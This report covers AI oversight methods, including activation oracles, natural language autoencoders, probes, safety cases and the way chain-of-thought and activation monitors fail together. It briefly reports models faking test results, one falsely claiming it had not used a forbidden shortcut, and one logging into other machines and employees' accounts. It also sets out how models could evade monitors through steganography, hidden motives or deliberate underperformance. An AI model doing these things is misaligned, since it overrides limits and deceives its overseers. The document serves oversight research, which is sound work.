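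Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples with known answers. The oracles had to answer questions about a model's standing instructions, give yes-or-no classifications of texts, and predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the ones whose activations they received. For a model with 8 billion parameters, training took only ten hours on one H100 chip.

They then tested the oracles on models with planted secrets. The oracles had to recover information that was not in the text, and their accuracy was low. In one test, 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle identified the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, models had learned biographies of fictional people. Given only the activations from a sentence containing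 a person's name, oracles for open models answered questions about that person correctly about 14 percent of the time, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was correct 35 percent of the time.

That condition matters because an oracle can also score well by inferring what the surrounding text said and answering from that. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives this as one reason the tools are hard to evaluate. An overseer who already has the text gains nothing from an oracle that only recovers it.

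Oracles also often guess wrong. They are not trained to express uncertainty, so they tend to answer even when they have little evidence.

### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic's method doesn't need questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a text z. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to recreate the activation. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

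Loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Share of variance explained = 1 − Loss / V

R is the reconstructor, and V is the loss from always guessing the average activation. If V were 0.50 and the reconstruction loss were 0.15, the text would explain 70 percent of the variance. Anthropic's finished systems explain 60 to 80 percent.

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, and added a penalty that limits how far the verbaliser can drift. To check for a private code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

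They also tested whether the descriptions capture something the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of its activations at the end of that line already mentioned "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. About half the time, the model switched to rhymes with "mouse" or "house".

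An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions of its activations mentioned the language long before the model wrote anything in it, which suggested that the model had inferred the user's native language from faint clues. This led the researchers to look for training examples with translated prompts and untranslated answers. They found some, which confirmed the problem independently of the activations.

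### How far to trust the descriptions

The descriptions often contain false statements. Researchers can check a description's claims about the prompt against the prompt itself, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial error rate that did not fall during training. One description of a passage on Korean history named a historical source that was not in the passage. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and true claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens. Removing true claims from a description damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to determine whether any particular claim was true.

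Claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check, because there is no text to compare them with. To check their measurement of evaluation awareness, the researchers changed things that should affect it. Steering the model towards or away from awareness moved the measurement in the expected direction on all six evaluations where they tried it. When they rewrote prompts to look more like real use, the measurement fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations.

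Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that the model was aware of being tested on 16 percent of runs in a test of destructive coding, although it never wrote that it suspected a test. The figure was 26 percent on a standard coding benchmark and less than 1 percent in real conversations. These comparisons are more informative than the percentages themselves, because the percentages depend on how many tokens were sampled. The researchers took descriptions from 50 random tokens in each run and counted the run if any showed awareness, so sampling more tokens would probably have given higher figures.

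In a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, its chain of thought mentioned a suspicion of being tested more often than descriptions of its activations did. Most of the 50 sampled tokens were outside the short passage where Claude wrote this, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to that passage did not mention the suspicion. An overseer who had replaced the chain of thought with the descriptions would have lost information.

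Anthropic also had an AI agent look for the hidden motive behind a model's odd behaviour. The model had learned to exploit supposed flaws in the system that graded its answers. Without access to the training data, the agent found this motive 12 to 15 percent of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3 percent of the time with other tools. The verbaliser had started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it may have supplied part of the answer from its own weights instead of reading it from the activations. An answer supplied this way still helps an auditor, but it is weaker evidence that the activations contained the motive. Agents that could search only the pretraining data, which included documents about those flaws, found the motive easily, and the autoencoder did not help them further. Agents that could also search the data from later training did worse, apparently because they looked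 mainly there, but the autoencoder raised their success rate.

### A second boundary

An overseer who uses a verbaliser is still reading text that may not match what happened inside the model. Like the original model, the verbaliser learned to write from people, which is why its text is readable. In this sense, a verbaliser moves the boundary between numbers and words to an earlier point in the process.

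A verbaliser's description still differs from a chain of thought in a way that matters for oversight. On long tasks, a model has to write something useful in its chain of thought because later forward passes build on it. The monitored model never reads the verbaliser's description, so the description can leave out important steps without affecting the model's work.

But training rewards the verbaliser for describing the activation, not for producing good answers. So when a model earns more reward by leaving its motive out of its reasoning, that doesn't train the verbaliser to omit the motive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a verbaliser may report honestly even when the model it describes would not, though they have not shown this. In one of their examples, Claude Mythos Preview used a forbidden programming shortcut, then added a line to its code claiming that it hadn't. The verbaliser's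 descriptions mentioned misleading a grader, but the model's written output did not. An overseer could have found the false claim by reading the code, but not the apparent motive.

Developers can also compare a description with the activation it came from, which they can't do with a chain of thought. But a description that explains 70 percent of the variance could still miss a dangerous intention in the other 30 percent. The verbaliser is also a full language model, so its description may include conclusions that it inferred from the activation but the original model never reached.

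A linear probe avoids this problem because it is too simple to generate another text that someone has to trust. But somebody has to choose in advance which property the probe will detect and find examples of it, while an overseer reading text can notice something that nobody thought to look for.

Verbalisers offer some of this flexibility but need much more compute. Anthropic's produces about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing a 10,000-token transcript at a single layer would take about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a much longer transcript. The choice of layer also matters. In the hidden-motive experiment, verbalisers trained on a later layer mentioned some of the model's odd preferences but not the motive behind them.

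### Google DeepMind's change of course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says such goals still feel far out of reach. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a long list of possible concepts, but this left significant errors that showed no sign of disappearing. Networks can also compensate when researchers disable one part, which makes experiments hard to interpret.

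The team now recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as reading the chain of thought, probing and steering. It sees partial understanding as useful. The steering of Sonnet 4.5 supports this view, since Anthropic did not need to know in detail how the model recognised tests.

Others are more optimistic about full understanding. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* cites progress in finding simpler circuits that accurately represent what a network does, and argues that such knowledge would make it much easier to establish what is really happening. One person who replied to the Google DeepMind post objected that expecting research to pay off within ten years discourages the open-ended curiosity behind many scientific discoveries.

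The disagreement is mainly about the future. Current tools for reading activations are better at raising suspicions than at removing them. If a deception probe detects nothing, the model may be honest, or the probe may have learned the wrong kind of deception. A chain of thought with nothing suspicious in it is similarly ambiguous. An overseer would need to reverse-engineer the model almost completely to conclude that the activations contained nothing else important.

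### What outside evaluators need

Inspecting activations also requires access to them. Most results on leading models come from the companies that built them, because outsiders can't run a probe on a model they reach only through its inputs and outputs. Apollo Research, which tests leading models before release, argues that outside evaluators should receive activations, the raw chain of thought, permission to fine-tune the model, and versions with fewer safeguards. If a company's own tests steer a model to suppress its awareness of being evaluated, outside evaluators should be able to do the same.

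Apollo Research has an obvious interest in better access, but its own experiments illustrate the need for it. In a project with OpenAI, it edited the written reasoning of the o3 model. Removing passages about being in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2 to 24.2 percent, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. The experiments required reading and editing the raw reasoning, but not access to activations. If a company keeps that reasoning private, outsiders can't inspect it any more easily than they can inspect activations.

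Under the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, adequate access for a company's own evaluators already includes activations where appropriate. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have equivalent access unless the company can show that they don't need it. It suggests running sensitive tests in isolated environments to protect trade secrets and security.

Activations are also much harder to hand over than text. In Gemma 3-4B, saving one vector per layer takes about 174 kilobytes per token, so a 10,000-token transcript would need about 1.7 gigabytes, while its text would fit in tens of kilobytes. Evaluators of larger models would probably have to run their tools on the company's computers, and would need a way to verify that the activations came from the model the company planned to release.

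## Safety cases and what they can rest on

Even with full access to a model's text, activations and actions, someone still has to use that evidence to argue whether the model is safe to train or release. Engineers in safety-critical industries, where the practice began, call such an argument a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

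A safety case consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects the two. Suppose a company claims that its coding agent can't copy its weights off the company's servers. The evidence might be that the agent failed in all 500 tests in which researchers asked it to try. The argument is the company's explanation of why those failures support the claim, for example that the test servers resemble the real ones and the agent was trying its best. If the agent failed on purpose, the test results are accurate but don't support the claim.

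Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that engineers begin a safety case by drawing a boundary around the parts of the world the designer controls. They then argue that the system is safe under stated conditions, which usually cover only its intended use and not use by an adversary. Long doubts that this method carries over to advanced AI, partly because a model working against its overseers would be an adversary inside the boundary.

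*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument a developer can make about a model: that it is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it is trustworthy enough not to try, or that credible AI advisers consider it safe. Inability is the easiest to argue, and early work concentrated on it. For example, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak et al., 2024) sets out an inability argument for cyberattacks. Developers can no longer make that argument for the strongest models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's own safety framework.

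A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would move the decision earlier, from release to training. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

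In November, OpenAI called monitorability "a core pillar" of its safety cases and predicted in the same study that monitorability would decline as models become more intelligent. The company can look at actions and activations, but so far it has also relied on the chain of thought.

### A case in two parts

The most detailed plan for a safety case that uses written reasoning is from Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*. It has two premises:

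- **Inability:** without its chain of thought, the model cannot cause the catastrophe.
- **Detection:** if the model uses its chain of thought to work out how to cause the catastrophe, a monitor will notice.

Schulz applies this to a model that tries to escape from a company's servers. Such a model would probably have to keep track of many intermediate steps, such as which accounts it can use and which transfers would attract attention. If it can't keep track of them all internally, it has to write some of them down, which gives the monitor a chance to catch the escape attempt.

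The plan only requires the text to contain the reasoning that the model needs for the catastrophe. The text may include irrelevant reasoning and leave out harmless work. It doesn't have to be a faithful record of everything that influenced the model, so the plan avoids the objection from Barez and colleagues that a chain of thought is not an adequate explanation. But the plan covers only one kind of harm at a time. If a model could cause a catastrophe without any monitorable reasoning, the developer needs a separate safety case for that route.

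The inability premise is hard to test. Schulz notes that testers can overestimate what a model does silently, because a model barred from writing a chain of thought can use its answer as a scratchpad instead. They can also underestimate it if the model deliberately does badly or if they forget that meaningless filler gives it more room to compute. Underestimates are the dangerous error because they can make a model look safer than it is. Filler raised some of Astra's scores, so a test without it could have led to this error.

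Models can stop producing readable reasoning in several ways, and these defeat different premises:

| What happens | Premise it defeats |
|---|---|
| The model does more within each forward pass, through better training, more layers or more loops | Inability, once the dangerous task fits into silent reasoning |
| Vectors replace written steps, as in Coconut | Inability, if testers leave the vectors on; detection, if they turn them off |
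| The text drifts into a private language | Detection, though a monitor can see that it doesn't understand |
| The model hides a second meaning in ordinary text | Detection, with no warning |
| The model reasons with concepts that people don't have | Detection, even if every word is familiar |
| The model writes out the work but not the motive | Detection, even if the text is perfectly clear |

The row on vectors depends on how testers define "without a chain of thought". If they turn the vectors off, the model may seem harmless in testing, but the monitor will have no text to read once the model is in use with the vectors on.

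Schulz calls the next three rows linguistic drift, steganography and alien reasoning, and groups them as "encoded reasoning". Drift is the least worrying, because garbled text is itself a warning. Developers often penalise a model during reinforcement learning for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, which should limit drift. But the same penalty could favour steganography, since a hidden code in normal-looking sentences would hardly change the model's measured behaviour.

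The last row describes a more basic problem for the plan. A coding agent that can't write a large program without its chain of thought would pass the inability test, but it could still silently decide to plant a security hole while writing only sensible remarks about programming. A better test would let the model write out the ordinary work and measure whether it can add the harmful part silently. OpenAI's secret maths test on Astra was similar, but its hidden task was much easier to spot than a small flaw in a program.

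Astra weakens both premises, because it can do more than earlier models without writing out its reasoning and has more control over what its written reasoning looks like. Neither ability shows that it can cause a catastrophe undetected, but a developer can't reuse a safety case written for an earlier model without repeating the tests.

The plan is about chains of thought, but it doesn't depend on tokens as such. Schulz says that for the approach to keep working, future systems must process language, need more computation than a single forward pass provides, and leave behind something that people can interpret as language, directly or through translation. A model like Coconut would qualify if a tool could translate its vectors well enough.

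### Five possible foundations

A developer could rest a safety case on something other than written reasoning. Five foundations are plausible, and each could turn out to be false in a different way:

| Foundation | What it assumes | What would falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Dangerous work has to pass through the text, and a monitor can recognise it there | A model does the work with no text, or with text that the monitor considers harmless |
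| A cap on opaque serial depth | Dangerous plans need more dependent steps than the cap allows | A model below the cap completes such a plan silently |
| Activation monitoring | The probe detects the property itself, and its training examples resemble real cases | The probe detects nothing during confirmed misconduct |
| Monitoring of actions | Harmful actions look harmful early enough for someone to stop them | Serious harm results from steps that each looked acceptable |
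| Evidence that alignment generalises | The model behaves as well in use as it did in tests | The model misbehaves in use after passing tests meant to rule that out |

UK AISI's May 2026 report, *Loss of Oversight*, covers most of these. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, charities and universities, and identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. They judged how likely and how severe each would be in the period before AI fully automates AI research, and concluded that newer methods are not yet mature enough to compensate.

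Taylor and colleagues regard the chain of thought as the most informative signal at present. It is also among the most persuasive evidence for decision-makers. An executive who has to delay a product will probably respond more readily to a sentence in which the model plans to cheat than to a probe score of 0.93. How long safety cases can rest on the chain of thought depends mostly on whether models that reason in vectors replace those that reason in text, and the experts disagreed about whether this will happen.

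A company can check whether a model complies with a depth cap before training starts, but nobody knows where to set the cap without an estimate of how much depth a dangerous plan needs. A cap at three times GPT-4's depth, for example, would have allowed Astra, which showed a large gain in silent reasoning. The cap would stop a sudden change, such as a model that takes a thousand latent steps, but it can't establish by itself that a permitted model is safe.

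Evidence that activation monitoring has failed is hard to recognise. A developer can find out that a deception probe missed something only by learning about the deception some other way. Taylor and colleagues call methods that examine a model's internals a promising backstop, but they don't think tools more advanced than probes are ready for most safety-critical work.

Monitoring actions depends least on how a model works, and would be just as possible for a model that reasoned entirely in vectors. Taylor and colleagues describe it as a floor for oversight. It works when a harmful action is obviously incriminating, but is not enough when the action could be innocent. It also has to be fast, because an agent could do a lot of damage in an hour. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something concerning, and its staff then have 30 minutes to show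 that the alarm is false before they are expected to pause the activity.

Alignment that reliably generalised would be the most attractive of the five foundations, because nobody would have to catch misaligned actions, but the evidence for it has already failed in practice. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that misbehaved during internal use in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, improved the model's training and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions and missed only ones it judged low severity. In one of these, the model noticed that a computing resource had disappeared and began logging in to other machines. It also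 tried and failed to log in to some that belonged to other employees.

The replay shows that the company can fix failures it knows about, but not that the model will behave well in new situations. Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that when a model does well on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training made it better behaved or just taught it to do well on such benchmarks. Training models to be more honest might eventually provide better evidence. Many of the experts interviewed for *Loss of Oversight* thought that, with enough effort, such training could become a central part of oversight, but they disagreed about whether the honesty would carry over from training to real use.

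Some of the five foundations in the table depend partly on others. A model's written reasoning supplies labels for deception probes, and developers read it to check whether the model behaved well in a test only because it recognised the test. If the reasoning became uninformative, the evidence for activation monitoring and for alignment would also weaken.

### When two monitors fail together

A natural response is to use several foundations at once, so that each makes up for the failures of the others. How much this helps depends on whether they fail in the same cases. Suppose one monitor reads the chain of thought, another reads activations, and each misses 10 percent of bad cases. If either can raise the alarm, a case escapes only when both miss it:

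P(both miss) = P(text monitor misses) × P(activation monitor misses, given that the text monitor missed)

If a text monitor and an activation monitor each miss 10 percent of bad cases and their failures are independent, the pair misses 0.10 × 0.10 = 1 percent. If the activation monitor always fails when the text monitor does, the pair misses 10 percent, so adding the activation monitor doesn't help.

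Even an occasional shared cause has a large effect. Suppose that in 5 percent of bad cases the model does something that defeats both monitors, and that in the remaining cases they fail independently, about 5.3 percent of the time each. Each monitor still misses 10 percent overall. Together they miss

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 × 0.053 ≈ 5.3 percent

of bad cases, more than five times the figure for full independence. Improving either monitor on ordinary cases would barely help, because nearly all of the remaining misses come from the shared cause.

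Both monitors could fail for the same reason. The same company may build both from the same base model. The developers may have labelled the probe's training examples by reading chains of thought, so the probe never learned to detect intentions that models don't write down. A model that recognises a test may behave well throughout it, leaving neither monitor anything to find. Schulz also describes a selection effect. When developers use a monitor to find and fix misbehaviour, the misbehaviour that remains is the kind the monitor misses. If they use both monitors this way, the kind that both miss will remain.

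To show independence, a developer would have to measure the second term directly. With 1,000 known bad cases, the text monitor should miss about 100. If the activation monitor also misses about ten of those 100, the failures look independent, whereas 50 would indicate a strong shared cause. Small samples are not enough, because even if none of 100 cases escaped both monitors, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent.

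The cases of misbehaviour used to test the two monitors must also come from somewhere other than the monitors themselves. If a company uses only past incidents that the monitors discovered, its sample will contain no case that both missed, and together they will seem to catch everything. Researchers can instead plant misbehaviour or use incidents revealed by user complaints or outside investigations. But a model that evades detection would misbehave in situations where both monitors are weak, and planted cases may not represent those situations. Even if the monitors' misses are independent across a random sample of cases, they may not be independent across the cases such a model would produce.

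Monitors of a model's text and actions may together catch more than they would if their failures were independent, as long as the model has to reason in text. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) notes in a footnote that the two kinds of monitoring interact. Without action monitoring, a model could do something blatant that took little reasoning, and if nobody could read its reasoning, it could plan carefully how to make a harmful action look innocent. With both monitors, a model that tries to deceive one is more likely to be caught by the other.

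Losing readable reasoning would therefore weaken both monitors. The text monitor would have less to read, and the action monitor would have to judge actions the model had planned more carefully. The two would also start to fail in the same cases, so a developer who had measured a joint failure rate of 1 percent with an older model could not assume it still held.

### What OpenAI changed after the Hugging Face incident

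OpenAI's monitoring combines several of these foundations. Before the summer of 2026, it concentrated on internal use and the largest training runs, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI expanded it that summer, after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks.

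The new system starts with probes that check activations at every token. Suspicious cases go to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, any available reasoning, and the full sequence of events. Written reasoning is therefore still part of the evidence, but it no longer determines which cases get a closer look. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the stages as activation probes, an AI reviewer, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation, and a human response. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

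If the reviewers see only what the probes flag, they cannot catch a case that the probes miss. If each stage independently misses 10 percent of bad cases, the two together catch 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent, which is less than either would catch alone. The benefit is fewer false alarms and a much lower cost. Developers can catch more bad cases by lowering the threshold at which the probes flag a case, or by also sending the reviewers a random sample of unflagged cases, which would show how often the probes miss something. OpenAI lists audits of current internal traffic among the ways it checks its monitors.

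Text is also useful after something has gone wrong. Logs of actions can show that an agent entered a system without permission, but they often can't show whether it misread an instruction, followed instructions on a malicious web page or pursued a goal it had picked up in training. Each of these causes needs a different fix. A chain of thought may be good enough to help investigators identify the cause, even if it is too unreliable for prevention, because they have time to compare it with the logs.

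Courts have a similar interest. Winter argues in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that unreadable reasoning weakens legal accountability. In a negligence dispute, for example, the injured party may have to show what caused the harm and whether the developer could have foreseen it. If an agent's reasoning exists only as activations, the developer holds both the evidence and the tools needed to interpret it. The injured party could at least read a written transcript and challenge what the developer says about it.

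Such a transcript would still be weak evidence of motive, since a model can write a plausible justification for something it did for another reason, and a court that treated the text as a confession could reach the wrong conclusion. The transcript would also matter less if lawmakers made developers liable for the harm their agents cause, whatever the reasons. The argument is therefore strongest where liability depends on causes and foresight.

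### Redwood's proposal for disclosure

Outsiders can't assess a safety case that depends on a model's architecture if the architecture is secret. Relatedly, Cotra thinks much of the talk about auditors is premature because companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control.

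A model's opaque serial depth is one of the few relevant quantities that an outsider could verify. In September 2026, Redwood Research proposed that companies publish independently verified figures for it. The figures would cover every general-purpose model, including internal prototypes, that is at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. Companies would report the greatest depth among models in real use and the depth of typical ones. They would also publish their method and apply it to open-weight models for comparison.

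The verifier might not need to see the designs. Redwood Research suggests that interviews with employees could be enough, if employees also had a way to report false statements to the verifier. This makes the proposal much easier for companies to accept, but the figures would be only as reliable as the employees' knowledge and willingness to speak.

Depth is an incomplete measure because agents that share parts of their attention caches may be able to communicate in ways that people can't read, while the depth of the whole system rises only slightly. Redwood Research therefore wants companies to say whether their agents exchange vectors or store memories as vectors.

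It also suggests a comparison that could reveal a change in hidden reasoning without disclosing the design. Companies would track a model's overall score and its silent score, which is its score when it may not write any reasoning. Suppose that, in the past, a 10-point gain in the overall score usually came with a 6-point gain in the silent score. If a new design raised the overall score by 10 points and the silent score by 15, the design probably moved reasoning out of the text. If the silent score rose by only 6 points, that would suggest the model had just become more capable.

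That distinction helps decide whether an architecture is at fault, but a safety case needs the silent score itself, because a model that improves at everything in the usual proportion could still become able to do something dangerous without writing out its reasoning.

Redwood Research also proposes that each company publish a policy explaining which designs it thinks would greatly increase hidden reasoning, what evidence would convince it that such a design is acceptable, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. Companies would reveal roughly how much they invest in such designs, so that debate could start before the models exist. Outside experts would receive the unredacted results of companies' monitorability tests and run their own tests, perhaps every six months.

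### The case for a simple rule

So far, the token output boundary has looked too crude to support a safety case alone, but it might still be a good rule. Most legal limits are crude in this way. The blood alcohol limit doesn't mark the exact point at which a driver becomes dangerous, but police can measure a driver's blood alcohol, drivers know the limit, and courts don't have to debate each driver's abilities.

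*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) gives reasons to prefer rules of this kind. Nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Companies would therefore submit complicated arguments that rest on judgement, and auditors would be under great pressure to approve them. Companies would probably carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". Auditors might also treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety. Westover prefers limits that are easy to state, such as a ban on using any AI model for AI research until six months after its creation, or a cap on the computing power that companies use for such research.

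Westover's examples concern the pace of AI research, but the same argument applies to a rule against models passing vectors from one reasoning step to the next. An engineer can tell before training whether a design breaks the rule. Hundreds of employees would know about a violation, and each company could be fairly confident that its competitors were following the rule. A requirement to keep reasoning "sufficiently monitorable" has none of these advantages, because the companies would disagree about what it means.

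A simple rule also makes it easy to build designs that follow its wording but defeat its purpose, such as one that converts activations into text and back again between steps. Sheffield and colleagues' definition of readable points excludes that design, but each exclusion makes the rule longer and harder to check. More seriously, a rule about architecture protects against a sudden jump in hidden reasoning, but other measures are needed to address the gradual increase as models learn to do more within each pass.

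A measured threshold could cover the gradual part. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary from the news site ai-today.org, developers would have to show at each new capability threshold that their safeguards were adequate. The first check would concern how well people can monitor the model. Perplexity would help determine when a model had reached a threshold.

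Perplexity is a sensible trigger for review because it is easy to measure and seems to track silent reasoning. But OpenAI has specified neither the first threshold nor the evidence that would pass the monitoring check. To decide whether people can monitor a model well enough, reviewers would still need the kind of results a safety case requires, including tests of what the model can do without writing out its reasoning and measurements of how often its monitors fail together.
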